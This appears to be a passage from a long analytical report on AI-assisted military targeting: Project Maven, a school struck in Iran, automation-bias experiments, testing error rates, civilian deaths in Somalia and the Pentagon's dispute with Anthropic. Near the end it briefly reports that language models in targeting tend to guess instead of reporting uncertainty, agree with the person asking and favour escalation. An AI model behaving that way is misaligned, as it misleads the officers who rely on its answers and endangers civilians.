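Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information about civilian activity and have stricter procedures for updating information on old targets before an attack.

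These changes address the right problem. The school had an online presence, and Albergotti notes that it appeared even in a scan of Iranian business listings. A program that compared target lists with public maps would have had a good chance of finding it.

Such a program would also take little staff time to run. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites, and that the program catches 95 percent of them while wrongly questioning 5 percent of the others. It would raise 59 queries on average, as the radar detector did with the same rates. If each query took an analyst an hour, five people could settle them in a 12-hour shift. A false alarm would only take up an hour and might delay an attack on a real military building, so planners can set a low alert threshold. The program would still miss about one outdated entry in every two lists of this size.

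However, Maven cannot correct the official databases by itself. If an analyst removes a school from a target list in Maven but nobody changes the database entry, another headquarters could later pick up the same entry. Something similar happened to the 2019 note. The changes will be safer if every correction automatically opens a task for the DIA, with a named person responsible for completing it.

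### Whether a longer review would have saved the school

Minab is weak evidence that more minutes alone would help. The military had about ten years to notice that the site had changed and almost seven to act on the analyst's note, and staff reviewed the building more than once in that time. An officer who spent another hour reading the same entry would probably have approved it again, because the entry, though wrong, was clear and consistent.

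The final review has the same problem. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have asked for a software comparison of old and new images. Without a newer image, they would have had little reason to suspect anything or ask for the comparison.

More time would help if planners used it to check every fixed target against a fresh source. If finding a recent image and searching public maps takes 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours of work, which 20 people could do in under 13 hours. Difficult sites would take longer, but planners could still have finished in the final 24 to 48 hours before the war. A lack of staff or rules is therefore a more likely explanation for unchecked targets than a lack of time.

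Tempo may still have contributed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Officers preparing 1,000 attacks for one day can give less attention to each and may be less willing to hold up the plan over one building. With 50 reviewers working around the clock, 1,000 targets a day allow 72 minutes of one person's time for each. At the average of about 340 a day over the first 38 days, each target could have had three and a half hours.

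More review time would help little unless reviewers were also required to consult new evidence. A commander could meet that requirement on the first day by adding staff, or with the same staff by attacking fewer places. Unlike adding staff, attacking fewer places also limits how many people die if the check fails.

### The protection that speed gives

The best reply to this argument is that a slow opening would get the attacker's own forces killed. Iran's radars and missiles threatened aircraft overhead, and its drones and ballistic missiles threatened bases across the region. A commander who spread the first day's attacks over a week would give Iran six more days to fire, hide its launchers and move its leaders. Klare reports that American officials also credited Maven's speed with keeping Iran from rebuilding what it had lost.

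The argument for striking quickly is persuasive for weapons that can shoot or move. According to White House figures cited by Klare, the more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days included about 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 in Iran's industrial base. A factory cannot fire at a pilot, and its machinery is hard to move in a day. Headquarters are a harder case because the people inside may leave after the first explosion. The need for surprise can therefore create a real deadline even for a fixed target.

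A planner could sort the list accordingly. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 opening targets could shoot, move or empty out, and that 20 reviewers are working at all times. Reviewing all 1,000 in one day allows 29 minutes for each target. If the other 700 can wait for two more days, the urgent targets get 96 minutes each and the rest get 82. The attacks that protect pilots still happen on the first day. Reports do not show where the Minab base would have ranked, although one independent investigation judged that its work was probably administrative.

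AI can help protect troops by delivering warnings faster, which doesn't require approving attacks faster. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites a general who said that AI had cut the time for getting threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew can turn away from a reported missile site at once, and if the report is wrong, it has usually lost only time and fuel. The military could keep this gain while taking longer to decide which buildings to bomb.

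Supporters of a fast opening also hope that it will shorten the war, which could save civilians as well as soldiers. The war with Iran has provided little evidence for this so far. By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. This does not prove that a slower start would have gone better, since Iran might have done more damage in the first weeks. But if the United States had nearly run out of targets within five months and was still fighting after nine, it could probably have spared another day to check the fixed targets.

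## Whether a short human check catches machine errors

Extra review time protects people only if reviewers use it to find the machine's mistakes. Supporters of a guaranteed minimum review time expect a person to find some mistakes even in a few seconds, while supporters of automatic fire expect a rushed person to add little. Several experiments are relevant, though most tested civilians and none involved real attacks.

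### When a check raises accuracy

A human check raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more machine errors than they introduce by overturning correct outputs. This test evaluates the person and the machine as a single system, as Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to do.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 percent of a machine's errors but overturns 4 percent of its correct labels. The table shows the effect on 1,000 labels.

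| | Machine right 80% of the time | Machine right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 120 of 200 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct labels overturned | 32 of 800 | 38 of 950 |
| Accuracy after review | 88.8% | 94.2% |

The same reviewer greatly improves the weaker machine and slightly worsens the better one. In general, review raises accuracy when

*c*(1 − *a*) > *oa*

where *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *o* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. This reviewer stops helping once the machine is about 94 percent accurate. As machines improve, reviewers have to become more careful about overruling them, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil.

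A check that lowers accuracy can still do more good than harm, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. If all 1,000 labels are proposals to attack, the reviewer of the better machine spares 30 harmless vehicles and lets 38 real targets go. The check does more good than harm if hitting a harmless vehicle is more than about 1.3 times as bad as missing a target. A crew defending a ship would usually consider missing a target the worse error.

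### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how far advice changes people's minds in a simple military task. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

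Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer. Their estimated chance of doing so peaked at 29 percent, compared with 19 percent for those least familiar with AI and 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners knowing enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits.

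These figures measure influence rather than error, because a changed answer may be right or wrong. The task was also very hard for the participants, who got 53 percent right in practice rounds without a time limit, when guessing would have given 50 percent. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so the results are a poor guide to how a trained aircraft spotter would behave.

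### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
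| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which people switched to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. This is good evidence that the cadets paid attention to how reliable an adviser was supposed to be.

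Kahn and colleagues describe the trials in the table's last row as ones in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But they count 516 such trials for the cadets, about as many as there were easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 44 percent is 519). Advice that is right half the time should contradict a first answer in only about half of those rounds. The 44 percent therefore probably includes many trials in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice.

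The poor quality of the advice also limits how widely the result applies. The adviser was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers, so a cadet who ignored it would have made no errors of this kind and lost no useful information. Ignoring software that is right 95 percent of the time would mean losing advice that is usually correct. The experiment also did not test whether cadets notice a threat that the software has failed to flag.

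Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' results but say they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets chose to take part. Testing the same cadets before and after a course on AI errors would show much more clearly whether training makes the difference.

### Advice that people cannot check

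Civilian participants deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In a simulated drone mission, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

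| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants could think for as long as they liked, but the extra time was of little use because the symbol was no longer visible and they could only weigh their memory against the robot's answer. Those who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to defer to the robot.

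Participants in the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues had nothing to check, as in a badly designed review. An officer who sees only a label and a confidence score is in the same position, however long the law allows for the decision. The experiment did not try to imitate real targeting, and its percentages are weak evidence of how often officers would defer.

### What happens when people have less time

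Human review clearly lowered accuracy in an experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the output of a simulated face recognition system that they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then gave a final answer.

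Participants were right 65 percent of the time before they saw the verdict and 79 percent afterwards. Accepting every verdict would have made them right 92 percent of the time. For every 100 pairs, they rejected about 13 more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Final accuracy rose only slightly with longer viewing, from 77.6 percent at 2 seconds to 79.8 percent at 10. However, the photographs disappeared before the verdict came up, so participants could not look again at a pair when they disagreed with the verdict.

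In an experiment by Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, people who saw an AI's answers scored higher than the AI alone. The 316 participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to an imaginary alien. The AI scored 70 percent, with half marks for second-best answers. People working against a timer scored 51 percent alone and 74 percent when they saw the AI's answer with the puzzle. The screen showed all the facts needed to check the AI, which probably explains much of the difference from the face experiment. In the face experiment, the machine also outperformed the people reviewing it by a much wider margin.

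Time pressure still made people who saw the AI's answer at the start less critical of it. When a timer recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle, they gave the same answer as the AI in 59 percent of the cases where its answer was wrong or second-best. Without a timer, they did so in 41 percent of those cases.

Medical experts were less affected in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 28 pathologists and other trained staff estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone first and with AI advice two weeks later, and half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold used in genetic testing.

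In 560 estimates made with the AI's advice, experts corrected 29 errors and abandoned 38 correct answers. The difference of nine could easily be chance, and some experts would probably have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. On average, the advice brought their estimates closer to the truth, but it did not measurably improve their answers to the yes-or-no question, and a decision to attack is also a yes-or-no question.

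| | With more time | With less time |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues: final accuracy | 79.8% (10 seconds) | 77.6% (2 seconds) |
| Swaroop and colleagues: score, AI's answer shown first | 77% (no timer) | 74% (timer) |
| Swaroop and colleagues: followed a wrong or second-best answer | 41% | 59% |
| Rosbach and colleagues: gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one | 7% (no countdown) | 7% (10 seconds) |

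The pathology experts did not abandon correct answers more often under the countdown, but when they did abandon one, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the countdown. Hua and colleagues also found no significant increase in how often people accepted the system's errors under time pressure, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few for a reliable comparison.

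People also did worse under time pressure in other tasks. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021) reports an experiment on baggage X-rays in which accuracy was 90.4 percent under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high time pressure. Most of the loss came from missed objects, not false alarms. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure had a strong negative effect on crowdworkers who used AI advice to spot deceptive reviews. Pressure to perform well had only minor effects.

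The effect of time pressure also depends on when it is applied. Swaroop and colleagues summarise experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Shortening the time before the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the time after the advice usually made people rely on it less. One explanation that fits both sets of experiments is that rushed people keep whatever answer they already have, whether it is their own or one the machine gave them first.

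### What carries over to trained crews

Military crews are more likely to show the same direction of effect than the same size of effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the pathology experiment further and found that even experts gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure. Those with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on it less. A crew that knows its aircraft and sensors well would probably also defer less than Holbrook's volunteers.

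Experience alone may not be enough to catch machine errors. Hua and colleagues note that people who check identity documents for a living often do no better than novices, while specially trained facial examiners do much better. Similarly, Patriot crews in 2003 had plenty of routine drill but little practice at recognising false alarms.

Real reviewers may also see far fewer errors than participants did at West Point and in the drone simulation, where the machine's advice was wrong half the time. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people accept more errors from a machine that is always highly accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers of highly accurate targeting software might therefore miss a larger share of its errors than the cadets did.

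In most of these experiments, people answered before they saw the advice. A targeting officer usually sees the machine's proposal first, so the closest match is the puzzle-solvers who saw the AI's answer at the start. The time pressure in the experiments also differs from that in real work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally face a pile of specimens rather than a countdown for each one, and an officer with a long target list works under much the same pressure.

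In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked with the timer on, they kept working fast when it was off. If crews behave the same way, a unit that trains to make 1,000 decisions an hour may also hurry decisions that could wait, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

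Swaroop and colleagues had some people solve each puzzle before showing them the AI's answer. Under time pressure, this cut the share of the AI's wrong or second-best answers that people followed from 59 to 44 percent, but raised the average time per puzzle from 41 to 55 seconds. The overall score rose only from 74 to 76 percent, partly because people who rely less on a machine also reject more of its good advice.

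The delay may be worthwhile for some reviewers and cases. In an exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent among the half of participants who relied on the AI most. The other half did about as well either way. People's tendency to over-rely was fairly stable during the session, so a force could test its reviewers and have the more trusting ones answer first, though soldiers might not fall so clearly into two groups.

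Having people answer before they see the machine's answer does not work if they cannot look at the evidence again. Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most still reversed their answer when the robot gave a different one. A ship's crew with 7 seconds also does not have enough time for this method.

### Showing evidence instead of a score

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that existing displays served experienced officers poorly in tense coastal scenarios. Their prototype plotted the history of each track, so an officer could see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. It also listed the evidence for and against treating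 the track as a threat, and the assumptions behind each view.

Eight expert teams worked through simulated scenarios with and without the prototype display. With it, they identified more of the critical contacts early, took more defensive actions and sent fewer messages to clarify what was happening. The drop in messages is encouraging because it suggests that officers spent less of their limited time asking each other for basic facts. More defensive actions are an improvement only if the teams took them against real threats. The number of harmless aircraft the teams fired on would be a better measure of whether the display could prevent another Vincennes.

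The study is 30 years old and small, but it is one of the few to test a display with experienced naval teams. It supports showing officers the facts they would otherwise have to ask for, and gives less support to having software explain its own conclusion. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow. The review also found that measures that make people verify the output themselves work best. For a building proposed as a target, that would mean showing a recent image, with its date, beside the old one.

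### Training on machine failures

Crews can practise on cases where the software is wrong, such as a friendly jet labeled as a missile. The cadets' results fit the idea that training helps, and the Navy's stress training also improved performance in tests, but neither result isolates the effect of practising on machine errors. Researchers could easily test this by training half of a group of crews on ordinary cases and half on cases with planted mistakes, then testing both halves on new errors under the same deadline.

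The training would also have to include correct outputs, because crews who see mostly machine errors may learn to reject everything. If the machine was right 95 percent of the time, and training raised the share of errors that reviewers corrected from 60 to 80 percent but also raised the share of correct labels they overturned from 4 to 8 percent, the accuracy of the final labels would fall from 94.2 to 91.4 percent.

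### Adding a second reviewer

The effect of a second reviewer depends on the rule for combining the two opinions. The table shows results for 1,000 labels from the machine that is right 95 percent of the time, assuming that each reviewer corrects 60 percent of errors and overturns 4 percent of correct labels, and that the reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Rule for overruling the machine | Errors corrected | Correct labels overturned | Final accuracy |
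|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 38 | 94.2% |
| Either of two reviewers objects | 42 | 74 | 91.8% |
| Both reviewers object | 18 | 2 | 96.6% |

Requiring both reviewers to object gives the best accuracy and takes little extra work, because the second reviewer only checks the 68 labels that the first rejected. But it leaves 32 errors in place. For optional attacks, letting either reviewer stop the strike would prevent 42 of 50 wrongful attacks, but 74 targets would be missed and the second reviewer would have to check everything the first accepted.

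The second reviewer should judge the case before seeing the first one's answer. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers most often when a well-trained human analyst disagreed with them, more often than when a well-tested AI did. Two officers who see each other's answers may therefore be little better than one. Hua and colleagues cite earlier face-matching research in which statistically combining independent judgements from people and machines worked better than using either alone.

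### The missing field records

No military appears to have published how often its reviewers reject targets proposed by AI, or how often those rejections are right. Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited. They consider the reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions probably incorrect, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Records of when officers opened and approved each file could help settle how long the checks took.

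The rejection rate alone is little help in judging whether reviewers catch the software's errors. If they reject 2 percent of proposed targets, the software may be nearly always right, or the reviewers may be barely looking. Forces also rarely learn whether a rejection was correct, because they do not attack the rejected target and may never investigate it further. Approved targets are easier to check afterwards, though a strike can destroy the evidence.

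A force could measure more directly how many machine errors its reviewers catch by planting false targets in the queue, with a safeguard to stop anyone attacking them. If reviewers catch about 60 percent of errors, the force would need roughly 90 planted cases to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. It could also plant real targets that analysts had already confirmed, to measure how many correct proposals the same reviewers reject. Staff could then repeat the test with 20 seconds, two minutes and ten minutes per case to see how much extra time changes both rates.

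## Whether error rates measured in tests hold in combat

A force needs to know how often the machine makes errors, as well as how many of those errors its reviewers catch. Firing thresholds, deferral rules and the value of a second look all depend on the machine's error rate. Developers usually measure that rate on recorded images or a test range, but an enemy has good reason to make the battlefield look different from either.

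### What the Maven figures measure

In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven's algorithms correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. The algorithms' accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions.

A single accuracy figure, such as 60 percent, could describe very different detectors. Suppose two detectors each examine 50 tanks and 50 lorries, and each identifies 60 of the 100 correctly. The table shows how differently they could perform in an area with 10 tanks and 990 lorries.

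| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Test: tanks recognised | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Test: lorries mistaken for tanks | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Test: accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Field: tanks missed | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Field: lorries flagged | 0 of 990 | 792 of 990 |

A program's error rate also depends on the mix of conditions. If a program is right 64 percent of the time in clear weather and 25 percent in snow, it scores 60 percent on a test where one image in ten shows snow. In a month when six images in ten show snow, it scores about 41 percent.

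The other public figures come mostly from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, and they measure different things. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), gives success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan and 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. It also reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine.

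That last figure is the most useful to a commander because it gives the number of false alerts directly. Suppose a unit searches 100 square kilometres containing 50 enemy vehicles, and the software finds 30 of them. It would also raise 1,000 false alerts, so only 3 percent of its alerts would be real. Twenty analysts spending a minute on each alert would need about 50 minutes to clear them.

False alarms are hard to avoid because the targets are so small. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told The Cipher Brief that an object of interest fills about 0.02 percent of a satellite's field of view. An image therefore contains about 5,000 patches of that size, and software that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would raise about five false alerts per image.

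No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. "We all want a report card," Whitworth said in the same interview, but he gave a figure for latency, which had improved by 80 percent in a year. Defense One (2025) reports that he credited this partly to work on the models' accuracy and efficiency. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes him on an exercise in which one targeting cell cut its timelines from hours to minutes. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as distinguishing objects "with high accuracy". The software has probably improved a great deal since 2024, so the 60 percent figure is a poor guide to its present performance.

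### How much testing a low error rate needs

Showing that errors are rare takes a very large test. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without an error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent test trials, the upper limit on its error rate, with 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n*. At that error rate, the chance of seeing no errors would be 5 percent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

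| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

At 20 test flights a day, 30,000 flights would take a little over four years. Even software that makes one error in 100,000 flights, ten times better than the requirement, has only a 74 percent chance of completing all 30,000 without an error.

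The friendly aircraft lost to Patriot missiles in 2003 show that proving error rates this low takes far more than ordinary testing. To show in advance that the system would hit fewer than two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, the Army would have needed about 61,500 friendly flights past its batteries without an error, more than the whole war provided.

Tests of how often a system misses threats are usually small because each trial needs a realistic threat. If a ship's system detects all 30 missiles in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 percent.

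Recorded data makes large tests cheaper, but the trials are seldom independent. A developer might take 30,000 images from 100 flights. If most errors depend on the day's weather, the camera or the type of vehicle, the system will tend to get the images from one flight all right or all wrong. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 3 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Simulation can generate millions of trials, but only of situations its designers thought to include.

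### Why a good result may not last

The 3/*n* limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that AI's success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to its performance in combat, because war is rare and unpredictable.

An enemy can also change what the software sees. Suppose one kind of camouflage net hides launchers from a detector but appears in only one test image in 10,000. The detector could pass the test, then miss every launcher once an enemy discovered the weakness and covered them all with that net. An enemy can similarly use decoys to cause more false positives than the tests did. Army Times described the target in the 18th Airborne Corps' first exercise as an inflatable tank, while OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) calls it a decommissioned one. If it was inflatable,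 the software succeeded by finding an object that would be a decoy in a war.

Most experience of such changes comes from Ukraine. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson recalls that the American algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in 2022. Staff gathered new satellite images of the tank column heading for Kyiv and had companies retrain the software on them overnight. Battle damage then changed how the tanks looked, and the algorithms had trouble recognizing those that had lost their turrets.

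Ukrainian developers have concentrated on a narrower task. A pilot picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a government-backed defence technology group, told Reuters in 2024 that most units' drones hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 percent. Reaching that rate would mainly show that the drones could cope with jamming, because a drone that flies into a decoy has still hit the target its pilot chose.

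Manson reports that automatic target recognition, which would let a drone choose its own target, has not been successful on the American attack drones she investigated. Maven's algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but fitting them to many different drones proved difficult and the software arrived late. Some planners would accept weaker recognition at sea, arguing that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone and almost anything left would be hostile. This argument depends on the share of remaining ships that are hostile, so a few fishing boats that missed the warning could undermine it.

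Better recognition would not prevent every mistake. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) considered the Minab strike an example of a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare. A program could have recognised the school as a building every time without any information about who was inside.

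Software updates create the same problem even on an unchanged battlefield, because the old error rate was measured on a program no longer in use. Hegseth's order calls for fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release, so a new test of 30,000 trials would have to run 1,000 a day. Testers can replay old recordings through the new version in hours, which is a good way to find faults the update introduced. But the replay is weaker evidence of a low error rate if developers have already used those recordings to tune the software.

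The NGA has invited companies to a 90-day process for accrediting image-recognition models, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Accreditation gives buyers some assurance, but its value in a war will depend on which conditions the testers included and whether updated models must be accredited again.

### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

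Records of real strikes avoid the artificiality of tests, but they make it harder to isolate the software's effect. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) used data from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The Intercept and Airwars published the investigation jointly in November 2026. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and adds the deaths per strike.

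| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike.

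The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The rounded figures imply about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before Maven and at least 31 out of 153 after. With samples this small, a gap at least that large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk had not changed. Reliably detecting a rise from 14 to 20 percent would take about 600 strikes in each period.

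In March 2017 President Trump also designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened an earlier requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. The campaign was already growing before Maven could have had much effect. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times the previous year's total, and Maven arrived only in the last weeks of that first year.

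Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, and only later found that it sometimes helped. The period after Maven arrived therefore includes an unknown number of strikes made without AI. A better comparison would start in April 2017, under the looser rules, and divide the strikes at the date when operators began to rely on Maven, but it would include even fewer strikes.

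The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. The investigation's two minimums add up to 104 in four years, more than Airwars' minimum for the whole period, so the investigation probably includes weaker reports or revised records. US forces had confirmed only five deaths.

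Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes firm conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible". The comparison does not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but it does not show that Maven made them more dangerous either, because looser rules could have hidden a real benefit.

The article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians. US Africa Command had disputed earlier allegations. According to The Intercept (2020), the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but a spokesman acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year. DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes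 in Somalia This Year* that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

A recognition test counts a detection as correct if the object is there, even if the people in it are civilians. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost an arm and his two friends died. He said they were on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the attack hit civilians even though the software had correctly detected a vehicle.

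Fast detection can also protect people. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When staff later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second. One replay is little evidence of how often this would happen, but it suggests that testers should measure how many civilians the software finds as well as how many targets.

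### Language models and the dispute with Anthropic

The language models in the Maven Smart System can make errors that an image test will not detect. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another. The same is true of test results, so a low error rate for recognising tanks is no evidence that a language model summarises an intelligence file correctly.

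A model that guesses when it should report uncertainty is especially risky when time is short, because a fluent answer gives the reader little reason to check it. Manson reports that models also tend to agree with the person asking and, in several studies, to favour escalation. Operators can have a model check its answer before showing it, but the model may repeat its mistake, as models often did in medical tests by Saketos and colleagues. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how often the models in Maven guess.

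Anthropic, whose Claude models supplied Maven's language functions, accepted their use in targeting support but not in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons and needed more testing, according to Manson. During contract talks in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, according to CSIS. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed early results.

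Manson reports that the Pentagon's main reply was that it could not work around a supplier's red lines. This argument addresses who should decide, but not whether the models are reliable enough. It is somewhat persuasive, because the military has to test weapons anyway and knows more than a software company about how it will use them. But published test results would make the Pentagon's case much stronger, and Anthropic could strengthen its own by stating a standard that a model could pass.

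Replacing Claude also means testing the new model's error rates. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, and each model will have its own pattern of errors, even if Maven's screens look the same.

### What operational testing could supply

Testers could update the 2024 accuracy figure with a fairly small test. If software finds about 60 percent of tanks, they would need about 370 independent examples to measure that rate to within five percentage points. Separate tests for desert, forest, snow, towns and camouflaged vehicles would take fewer than 2,000 examples in total. Testers would also need images without tanks to count false alarms per square kilometre.

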